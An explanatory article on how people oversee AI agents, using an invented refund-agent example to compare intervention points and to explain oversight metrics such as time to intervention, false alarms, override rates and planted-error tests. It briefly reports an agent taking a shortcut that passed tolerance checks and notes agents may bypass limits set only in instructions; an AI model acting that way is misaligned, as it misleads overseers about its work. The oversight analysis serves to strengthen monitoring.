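# When people should step in on AI systems, and how to measure whether they do it in time

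## What it means for a person to step in, and at which points they can

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Intervening means correcting or stopping the system if something goes wrong. Such oversight was difficult before today's AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check that the machine does it well.

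AI agents have made the problem more pressing. An agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that plans a task in several steps and carries it out with tools such as databases, email and payment systems. Its mistakes may delete a file or transfer money, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that the reader may still ignore. Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use agents hand over discretion as well as labour, because the agent also works out how to reach the goal. Whoever runs such a system has to choose its intervention points, the places in the workflow where a person can approve, change or stop what the system does.

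### One refund, five places to act

In an invented example, an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. At 10:00 a customer writes that a €40 kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, decides on an amount, emails the customer and sends a payment order to the shop's bank. The customer's order also included a €360 coffee machine, and at 10:01 the agent mistakes the order total for the kettle's price and decides to refund €400. At 10:02 it emails the customer, promising €400. The bank makes the day's payments at 18:00, and the shop can cancel any of them until then.

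The shop could have acted weeks earlier by setting permissions. A manager might have given the agent read-only access to the order database and capped the refunds it can pay alone at €100. At that stage the manager has no actual cases to review and can only plan for mistakes they can imagine, but everything can still be changed and no customer is waiting. Later, though, a customer with a sound claim for €300 would have to wait for a member of staff. The cap would have stopped the €400 payment, but it wouldn't stop a €40 refund for a kettle that arrived intact. Passi and Singh call this kind of work steering, and they stress how much it demands of people, who must anticipate failures before they have seen any.

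The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends building such limits into the agent's tools, especially for riskier actions. An agent may bypass or lose track of a limit that exists only in its written instructions. One of the framework's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits.

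With prior approval, the system waits for a person's consent before it acts. The reviewer sees one proposed refund and can still reduce it, refuse it or ask the customer for a photograph. The customer has to wait, and the shop pays for the reviewer's time. At 400 requests a day and three minutes each, checking all of them takes 20 hours of work. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, since few people can decipher a long log. But a request that showed only the customer's name and "€400" would be too short, because it would leave out the order lines that reveal the error.

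With live monitoring, the system acts without waiting while a person watches and can interrupt. The watcher can change only the steps that haven't happened yet. Someone who notices the wrong amount within the minute can stop both the email and the payment, but by 10:05 the promise is in the customer's inbox and only the payment can still be cancelled. This requires someone at the shop to watch continuously. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argue that a few well-chosen cues help more than a complete log. The laboratory had no live dashboard, but its lead researcher checked an agent's analysis with a simple plot of the left and right leg tips of a walking fly. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. The shop's equivalent might be a screen that shows each refund beside the price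 of the item in the complaint.

Escalation spares the person most of this watching, because the agent, or a program that checks it, passes on only selected cases, preferably with the reason for the referral. If the system holds the refund in the meantime, the person can change as much as under prior approval, and only the customers in those cases wait. Oversight then depends on selecting the right cases. The refund agent misread the order without detecting any uncertainty, so it would not have asked for help, but a separate rule comparing the refund with the item's price would have caught the error. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases as a common false assumption about oversight. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a mechanism for deferring to a person. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default when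 it cannot reach a human supervisor. In the shop, this would leave the refund unpaid and the customer annoyed.

In after-the-fact review, a person examines actions that have already taken effect. The reviewer can see more than anyone who could have stepped in earlier, including the outcome, but can change the least. They can repair the agent so that it gets the next refund right, and ask the customer to return €360. The review doesn't delay anyone, but errors remain uncorrected, and may repeat, until it takes place.

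The record can also take a long time to read. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Checking only the answer would be quicker, but it can miss a bad procedure. In the biology laboratory, an agent was supposed to average the movement of each fly and then average across the group. It instead used a single fly to represent them all, and its figures happened to fall within the permitted tolerance. The team found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

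### Reversibility and the time budget

Reversibility, the ease with which someone can undo an action, limits which of these points the shop can choose. So does the time budget, which is the time between the start of a problem and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented. In the example, the time budget for the wrong amount is one minute for the email, from 10:01 to 10:02, and 7 hours and 59 minutes for the payment. A clerk who checks the day's refunds at 17:00 would be in time to stop the payment but far too late to stop the email promising the wrong amount.

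IMDA treats reversibility as one factor in how much damage an agent can do. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it cannot take back an email it sent to people outside the company. Actions that create obligations, such as entering a contract or making a sale, are also hard to undo.

Live monitoring therefore protects against a harm only if a person can notice the problem, decide and act within the time budget. Prior approval removes that time limit, since the action does not begin until the person answers, but it is unsuitable where delay is dangerous, as when a car is approaching an obstacle. After-the-fact review suits actions that someone can undo, or whose harm the organisation can bear. Where neither prior approval nor live monitoring is workable and the harm is permanent, the remaining option is to withhold the system's permission to take the action.

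Dayos, an automation company whose case study IMDA published, sorted its internal IT requests by scoring each type on the severity of a mistake, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent without an engineer's involvement, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
- For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve.
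- The last 10%, including security changes, the agent does not touch.

The case study gives no error counts, so it is evidence that a firm can organise its work this way, but not that doing so prevents mistakes. Dayos also seems generous in putting access requests in the fully reversible group, because withdrawing access that the agent granted wrongly does not undo what somebody read before the audit.

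### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Policy documents often reduce these options to two phrases, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The European Commission's expert group on AI defined both in its 2019 ethics guidelines, which Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* summarises. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, like a shop clerk who approves each refund. According to the guidelines, this is often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene while engineers design the system and can monitor it in operation, like a manager who sets the refund caps and then watches the agent work. Escalation and after-the-fact review don't fit either phrase as neatly.

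*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three traditions, each of which gives the person a different role. In aviation the person prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons they authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning they give feedback that helps train the model. Someone using an AI agent today may be doing all three at once.

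Both phrases describe a person's position in the process, and a person can hold that position without catching any errors. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's public employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally involved in every decision and had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), explains that under European data protection guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it.

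### What a person needs in order to notice and to act

A more useful test is whether the person could have caught the error at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. Each precondition can fail separately, as the €400 refund shows.

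| Precondition | What it requires | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant cues reach the person in time | The order lines sit in a program the reviewer cannot open |
| Information detection | The person notices the cues | The kettle's price appears in small type under ten other entries |
| Information interpretation | The person judges the cues correctly | The reviewer sees €400 and assumes a goodwill payment |
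| Oversight capability | The person has the authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation to act | The reviewer spots the error but has no right to cancel payments |
| Intervention feasibility | An action exists that would still help, at a bearable cost | The bank has already paid |

Gaube and colleagues worked through four applications: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they identified a risk that two overseers would each leave the problem to the other. They did not measure whether overseers who meet all five preconditions catch more errors, so the list is more useful for explaining why oversight failed than for showing that it works.

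Their list draws on earlier work by Sterz and co-authors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises that earlier version as four requirements: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (an exhausted reviewer lacks it) and fitting intentions. Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that intentions matter in practice. Between 2016 and 2019 it matched tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the notices, but management set targets for volume, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

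People also need enough time to check an AI system's work. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

Even a well-placed reviewer with enough time can get worse at the job. Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts as the number of alerts, or the share that are false, grows. A clerk who has approved 90 correct refunds in a row may only glance at the next one, for €400. Mitchell and colleagues call the same pattern "approval fatigue" when it occurs in people who supervise agents.

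Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can mislead even a reviewer who is not tired. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Sending fewer alerts should ease fatigue, but it will not necessarily remove this bias. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people grow complacent, so a better agent may even make the bias worse.

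IMDA suggests watching for both problems by tracking how long reviewers take and the override rate, which is the share of the agent's actions that people reject or change. A low override rate may mean that the clerk approves refunds without checking them, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. The shop can tell which only if it also knows how many wrong refunds the clerk was given to review.

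## How intervention time, false alarms and compliance are measured

The shop's override rate was hard to interpret because nobody knew how many wrong refunds had reached the clerk. Other common measures of oversight have similar gaps. An average response time may leave out the alerts that nobody answered, and a system with a 1% false positive rate can still produce alerts that are nearly all false.

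### How long it takes a person to step in

Time to intervention runs from the start of a problem until a person's action takes effect. Suppose the shop has added the rule that compares each refund with the price of the item in the complaint. The agent decides on the €400 refund at 10:01, and the rule, which runs every few minutes, raises an alert at 10:04. The clerk opens the alert at 10:10, reads the order lines, and decides at 10:12 to cancel the payment. The bank confirms the cancellation at 10:15. Those 14 minutes consist of four intervals:

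- detection, from the wrong decision to the alert (3 minutes)
- acknowledgement, from the alert until the clerk opens it (6 minutes)
- decision, from opening the alert until the clerk chooses what to do (2 minutes)
- effect, from that choice until the cancellation takes hold (3 minutes)

The split is useful because each interval can be shortened in a different way. Running the rule more often shortens detection, and more staff or fewer alerts shorten acknowledgement. A clearer screen shortens the decision, and a direct link to the bank would shorten the time the decision takes to have an effect. A log that starts at the alert and stops at the clerk's click would cover only 8 of the 14 minutes. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into stages, in which a person monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Their loop has no separate stage for acknowledgement, although it is the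 longest interval in this example.

Detection is often the hardest interval to measure, since someone has to work out afterwards when the problem began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter the work of language-model agents, recommends recording detection delay where the information needed to trace an error is missing. It also cites Pan and co-authors' survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. For agents, it is useful to count steps as well as time, because ten steps may take one agent a minute and another an hour.

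Averages of these times can mislead. Suppose that the time budget is 5 minutes and that ten problems each trigger an alert the moment they begin. People deal with eight of the problems in 2 minutes each and with one in 60 minutes, and they never deal with the tenth. They are in time for eight problems out of ten, or 80%, but the mean for the nine handled alerts is (8 × 2 + 60) / 9, or 8.4 minutes, which wrongly suggests that they are usually late.

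The mean also makes the team look better than it was, because it leaves out the tenth alert, which has no response time. If the staff had ignored the 60-minute alert as well, the mean would have fallen from 8.4 minutes to 2, even though they would have dealt with one fewer problem. A manager who rewards a low mean therefore gives staff a reason to ignore difficult alerts. Entering the length of an eight-hour shift for the unanswered alert would raise the mean to 55.6 minutes, but that figure depends mostly on the length of the shift. The median of all ten is 2 minutes whichever number the manager enters, and it does not reflect the two failures.

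The share handled in time avoids these difficulties, provided that its denominator contains every known problem:

share in time = problems stopped within their time budget / all problems

If the shop later discovers two more problems that never triggered an alert, the share of problems handled in time falls from 8 out of 10 to 8 out of 12, or 67%. Each problem also needs its own time limit. The clerk who cancelled the €400 payment after 14 minutes acted hours before the limit for the payment but 13 minutes after the limit for the email. The median intervention time and the number of unanswered alerts are still worth reporting beside the share, since they help explain why it is low.

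### Why most alerts can be false when the false positive rate is 1%

Alerts take up a reviewer's time whether or not they are true. To count the two kinds, suppose an agent carries out 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Rounded to whole actions, the results are:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
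| Flagged | 9 (hits) | 100 (false alarms) | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 (miss) | 9,890 (correct rejections) | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The usual measures all come from this table, and they differ in what they divide by.

- False positive rate = false alarms / all harmless actions = 100 / 9,990 = 1%
- Miss rate = misses / all dangerous actions = 1 / 10 = 10%
- Hit rate = hits / all dangerous actions = 9 / 10 = 90%
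- Precision = hits / all alerts = 9 / 109 = 8%

About 100 of the 109 alerts are false. A reviewer who hears that the detector has a 1% false positive rate may expect one alert in a hundred to be wrong, when the true share is 92 in a hundred. The reason is the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the harmless group is far larger than 90% of the dangerous group. With base rate p, hit rate h and false positive rate f, the general formula is:

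precision = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same detector would produce 900 hits and 90 false alarms, and its precision would be 91%. A supplier can therefore accurately report high precision from a test set with many dangerous actions, while the buyer gets 8% because dangerous actions are much rarer in actual use.

A detector's precision is higher in an experiment than in real use if the experiment makes targets more common. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave professional airport screeners X-ray images and a simulated explosives detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%, which are realistic for such machines. Because 12% of the images contained a bomb, 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct, a precision of 60%. Real bombs are much rarer.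 If, hypothetically, 10 bags in a million held a bomb, the same detector would raise seven or eight true alarms and about 70,000 false ones.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The detector in the table classifies 9,899 of 10,000 actions correctly, or 99%. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 9,990 correctly, or 99.9%, but would miss every dangerous action.

The false positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a task of 200 harmless actions has an 87% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

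The miss rate is the hardest of these figures to obtain. Reviewers see the flagged actions, so they can count hits and false alarms as they work, but the one missed action is among 9,891 that nobody has looked at. A random check of 500 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding it. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which improves the odds of finding missed actions. The results then need weighting because the sample is no longer representative.

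### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Someone who finds 100 false alarms too many can ask for a less sensitive setting or for a better detector. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, distinguishes these two changes. Suppose the detector gives each action a suspicion score. Dangerous actions tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The designer sets a threshold, and the detector flags every action that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones. Researchers call a low threshold a liberal criterion and a high one a conservative criterion, and often describe the threshold's position with a number called beta.

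How far apart the two groups of scores lie is a separate property, the detector's sensitivity. Its usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the detector above, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(1%) is −2.33, so d′ is 3.6. A detector that guessed at random would flag dangerous and harmless actions equally often, so its d′ would be zero. The formula assumes that the scores for dangerous actions and the scores for harmless ones form bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not do.

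On that assumption, we can calculate how each change would affect the 10,000 actions. The counts are averages, so they need not be whole numbers.

| Change | d′ | Dangerous actions flagged, of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Lower threshold | 3.6 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Higher threshold | 3.6 | 5 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Better detector | 4.4 | 9 | 10 | 47% |

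Lowering the threshold almost eliminates misses but produces ten times as many false alarms. Raising it makes the alerts credible but lets half of the dangerous actions through. Only the better detector removes false alarms without adding misses. A supplier who says a new version misses fewer problems may only have lowered the threshold. The buyer can check this by comparing how much both versions miss at the same false positive rate.

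Designers tend to choose low thresholds. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in safety-related workplaces to a "fail-safe" approach, in which the alarm sounds at the slightest deviation so that it misses as few critical events as possible. This approach is reasonable if false alarms do little harm, which depends on how people respond to them.

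The difference between accuracy and sensitivity also affects how many cases people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. One likely explanation is that the second system was better at identifying its own doubtful answers, an ability that accuracy does not measure.

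### Three things that people call compliance

"Compliance: 95%" on a dashboard could mean at least three things: that people act on alerts, that they follow the review procedure, or that the organisation meets its legal requirements.

The compliance rate is the share of alerts on which people take the action the alert calls for. Huegli and colleagues counted a screener as complying if they marked the alarmed area and judged that the bag contained a threat, whether or not the alarm was correct. A high rate by this kind of definition is not always good. If each of the 109 alerts calls on the reviewer to block the action, a perfect reviewer blocks only the 9 dangerous actions and has a compliance rate of 8%. A reviewer with a rate of 95% has blocked more than 90 harmless actions. But if the alert only calls on the reviewer to open the case and look, the perfect rate is 100%. A reported compliance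 rate should therefore state which action it counts, and it is more informative when given separately for true and false alerts.

Compliance with a procedure is about whether the reviewer completes the required steps. Suppose the shop requires its clerks to open the order, compare the refund with the item's price, look at the customer's photograph and record a reason. Over 100 refunds, a clerk does everything except compare the prices. The shop could correctly report that the clerk completed 75% of the required steps or 0% of the reviews, but readers couldn't tell from either figure that the clerk skipped the step that would have caught the €400 refund.

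Legal compliance means that the organisation has done what the law requires, such as giving someone the authority to override the system. Some firms summarise this in a compliance score, which has no standard formula. Gaube and colleagues warn that criteria for compliance with oversight rules are difficult to turn into measurable quantities, and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough. An organisation may well pass a compliance assessment even if the person with authority to override the system approves everything. The section on the EU AI Act covers what can be scored.

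### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance is the tendency to take no action while it is silent. A clerk who stops a flagged refund is complying, and one who lets unflagged refunds through without reading them is relying. An alert system saves labour through reliance, because the clerk can do other work while there are no alerts.

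The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In his experiment, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning light. They partly adjusted to how trustworthy the light was, but throughout the experiment they kept responding to warnings that carried no information.

If people used alarms perfectly, compliance and reliance would be independent. Compliance should depend on precision, also called positive predictive value, which indicates how far to believe an alarm. Reliance should depend on negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are really harmless, which is 9,890 out of 9,891 in the table of 10,000 actions. False alarms would then weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance. A designer could choose which error to reduce based on which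 response matters more.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. When the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, the student had to press a key as fast as possible. After practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a failure. One group had no alarm, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with faulty alarms knew which kind of error to expect.

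False alarms reduced compliance, as the theory predicts. Students in the false-alarm group took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group with the perfect alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so the delay suggests that they were checking the gauge first. They also agreed with 35% of the false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alarm missed most failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded.

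The researchers measured reliance by how well students did the joystick task in the seconds before any alarm or failure. Someone who trusts the alarm to catch failures can give the joystick full attention, so poor tracking suggests that they are watching the gauge. As expected, students whose alarm missed some failures tracked worse than those with a perfect alarm. Students who had false alarms also tracked worse, even though their alarm had never missed a failure, so false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

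Overall, students did worse with the alarm that gave false alarms than with no alarm. Their own ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) was 2.04 with that alarm and 3.03 without an aid. With the miss-prone alarm it was 2.61, which did not differ reliably from the unaided group. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms reduce trust in the whole system because they are more noticeable than misses, which a person may never discover. They also consider that the many extra sounds may have distracted the students.

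These effects are unlikely to be the same size in other settings, because there were only about eight students per group, a gauge failed in every second trial, and one group heard false alarms in 80% of the trials without a failure. Still, the students in that group became slow and distracted even though 40 of their 72 alarms were true, a precision of 56% compared with 8% in the example above.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) later found the same asymmetry in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. They varied both predictive values and found that compliance did not depend on how trustworthy the silence was, whereas reliance depended partly on how trustworthy the alarms were. The asymmetry appeared in people's response times and in how much evidence they required before acting, but not in their own estimates. Other studies have found that misses also lower compliance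 slightly, so the asymmetry may be a matter of degree.

*Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022) pooled 68 data points from 8 publications on people who followed a system without seeing the data behind it. People were more likely to act on alarms (compliance) when the alarms were more often right, and more likely to take no action during silence (reliance) when silence was more often right. They adjusted their reliance more than their compliance. Eight publications are a small basis after 25 years of research. The paper recommends reporting hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections separately, because researchers cannot tell from a single reliability figure which kind of error people were reacting to.

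Driving studies give mixed results on whether false alarms reduce compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored sound warnings about road hazards in both the more and the less reliable condition. The paper describes this as consistent with the idea that many false alarms reduce compliance, but notes that some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. One of those studies found that drivers who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard.

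Training and expertise may explain some of the variation. The 99 airport screeners whose results Huegli and colleagues analysed complied much more with correct alarms than with incorrect ones, so they were neither obeying nor ignoring every alarm. However, the detector looked only for explosives, and it sometimes framed a harmless spot in a bag that contained a knife elsewhere. Screeners whose detector made such errors missed about 8 percent more knives than screeners whose false alarms fell only on harmless bags. Neither a compliance rate nor the detector's false positive rate would reveal this harm, because the overlooked knife lies outside the area the alarm was about. The screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire would not reveal it either, as they hardly differed between the groups.

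### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate is easy to calculate from a log, which may be why organisations like it. But it mixes the quality of the system with the attention of the reviewer:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × share of correct recommendations rejected

The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer stops. Suppose two shops each have a clerk who reviews 1,000 of an AI agent's refunds and never rejects a correct one. In the first shop, the agent gets 10 refunds wrong and the clerk stops all 10. In the second, the agent gets 100 wrong and the clerk, who is barely looking, also stops 10. Both shops report an override rate of 1%, but the catch rate is 100% in the first shop and only 10% in the second, which pays out 90 wrong refunds.

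The EDPS gives a real case with the same ambiguity. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of further domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed because the system was usually right, or because disagreeing took effort and courage. To tell which, the auditors would need to know how many assessments were wrong and how many of those the officers changed. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* similarly notes that the same unsuitable level of compliance or reliance may indicate too much use of automation or too little.

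A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a careful reviewer with a poor system or from one who distrusts a good system. Changes over time are ambiguous too. If overrides fall from 5% to 1% in the months after an update, the system may have improved or the reviewer may have grown tired.

### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners with cases whose answers are already known. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a program that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag for the screener to find. Many countries require the system by law. Airports use it partly to give screeners practice at finding things they would otherwise almost never see, and partly to identify those who miss too many. According to the EDPS, screeners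 learn immediately whether they found or missed the planted item. The EDPS suggests using similar simulated anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions.

In the two shops, a manager could slip 50 wrong refunds into each clerk's queue. They should resemble the agent's real mistakes, and the payment program has to discard them if the clerk approves them. The results would separate the clerks at once:

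| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Real refunds reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Override rate on real refunds | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors stopped, of 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 10% |
| Estimated real errors (overrides / catch rate) | 10 | 100 |

The last row gives a useful by-product, an estimate of how many real errors the agent made. If the second clerk stops a tenth of the planted errors and 10 real ones, there were probably about 100 real ones. This works only if the planted errors are as hard for clerks to spot as the agent's own, and if all the overrides were justified.

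Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a clerk stops 9 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Stopping 45 of 50 gives the same 90% but narrows the interval to roughly 78% to 97%. Planted errors take up working time, so a shop may need several months to test each clerk on enough of them.

A more awkward problem is that the inserted threats sometimes look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that merging the images can leave visible traces, and that the combination of bag and weapon can make no sense. A screener who learns to recognise the traces can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. In the shop, planted refunds that always came from invented customers with similar names would have the same fault.

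Planting errors also makes errors more common. In airport screening, according to Huegli and colleagues, planted images and covert tests raise the share of bags with a prohibited item from an extremely low natural level to about 2–4%. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the catch rate in a test may be higher than it would be without the test. However, an airport that plants threats continuously gets some of that extra vigilance every day.

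One way to check reviewers without inventing errors, mentioned by the EDPS, is to record their own judgement before showing them the system's. If the clerk first records a refund of €40 and then accepts the agent's €400, the log shows that the agent's figure changed the clerk's mind. This takes longer and doesn't work when the reviewer has only seconds.

A second person can also re-examine a random sample of the refunds that the clerk approved. In the second shop, 90 of the 990 approved refunds were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about nine of them. That would be enough to show that the clerk was missing errors, and because the errors are real, there would be no doubt about whether the test was realistic. If an agent makes only one mistake in 10,000 actions, a sample of the same size would almost certainly contain no mistakes, so it couldn't show whether the clerk was paying attention.

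## Deciding which steps need a person, and how many alerts to send

Once the shop has estimated a clerk's catch rate, it can work out whether a review saves more than it costs. The clerk in the second shop, who stops only one wrong refund in ten, may cost more than the mistakes they prevent. The answer also differs between steps, since a wrong payment costs more than a wrong search in the order database.

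### A cost test for one review step

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the company is deciding whether a person should approve each payment first. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong and L the loss if a wrong payment goes through. Without review, the company loses p × L per payment on average. A reviewer who catches a share d of the wrong payments reduces this loss to p × (1 − d) × L, but the company then pays for the reviewer's time (c) and the delay (D). The reviewer will also mistakenly reject a share f of the correct payments, at a cost of W each, which adds (1 − p) × f × W.

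The review pays if the total with it is lower than the total without it:

p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × W + c + D < p × L

Collecting the losses on one side gives a shorter form:

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × W + c + D

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong (p = 0.1%) and loses the company $10,000. Each review costs $2 in staff time and $1 in delay, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of correct payments, which costs $50 each time. The right side is then 0.999 × 0.01 × $50 + $2 + $1, or about $3.50. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors prevents an average loss of $9 per payment, so the review saves money. A reviewer who catches 20% prevents only $2 per payment, and the company would save money by dropping the review. The break-even catch rate is 35%. A company that has never measured its reviewers'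 catch rate can't tell whether the review saves money.

L should include only the loss that the review prevents. If the company could later recover $6,000 of a wrong payment, L is $4,000, and even the better reviewer prevents an average loss of $3.60 per payment, barely more than the review costs.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a simpler test for software that reads financial documents. Review is worthwhile if the chance that the software is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that the result is still wrong after review. If an error costs less than the review, review is never worthwhile, however doubtful the result. The paper mentions that a practical model may also have to include delay and errors introduced by reviewers, and the longer test above includes both.

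That test assumes that the reviewer can only approve or reject. When the reviewer makes the decision afresh, they improve the results only if they are right more often than the model on the cases it hands over. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined this with software that predicts from weather and river data whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. On the days that the software passed to a simulated expert, it would have been right about 93% of the time alone, so an expert with 90% accuracy made the results worse and one with 95% accuracy improved them.

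The test works best for small, frequent losses. It treats one $10 million loss as equal to a thousand $10,000 losses, although the single large loss might bankrupt the company. The chance of a rare error is also hard to estimate. If someone checks 1,000 payments and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the figure used here. For severe and permanent harm, withholding the permission is safer than relying on such an estimate.

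### The refund agent, step by step

These figures for the shop are invented. A clerk costs €30 an hour, so a full check of three minutes costs €1.50 and a quick check of one minute costs €0.50. In full checks, the clerk wrongly rejects 2% of correct refunds. Each wrong rejection costs €20 in complaints and lost business. The customer's wait adds €0.50 to each full check. For quick checks, only the clerk's time counts.

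| Step | Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | Catch rate (d) | Loss prevented per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | 2% | €5 | 90% | €0.09 | €0.50 |
| Judge whether the claim is genuine | 5% | €40 | 10% | €0.20 | €2.38 |
| Set a refund of up to €100 | 1% | €40 | 90% | €0.36 | €2.40 |
| Set a refund above €100 | 3% | €250 | 90% | €6.75 | €2.39 |
| Write the email | 1% | €15 | 90% | €0.14 | €0.50 |
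| Send the payment order | 0.1% | €60 | 90% | €0.05 | €0.50 |

Only refunds above €100 are worth checking every time, and the mistaken €400 refund is one of them. The catch rate of 90% assumes that the clerk sees the order lines. Without them, the clerk could answer in 20 seconds but might catch only 10% of the errors. The review would still cost about €1.05, because customers would still wait and the clerk would still reject some good claims, but it would prevent a loss of only €0.75.

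A clerk will catch few false claims, however long they look, because they read the same records as the agent and can't tell from them whether a kettle really arrived broken. Asking for a photograph might raise the catch rate to 60%. The review would then prevent an average loss of €1.20 on a €40 claim, which is still too little to justify it, but €7.50 on a €250 claim.

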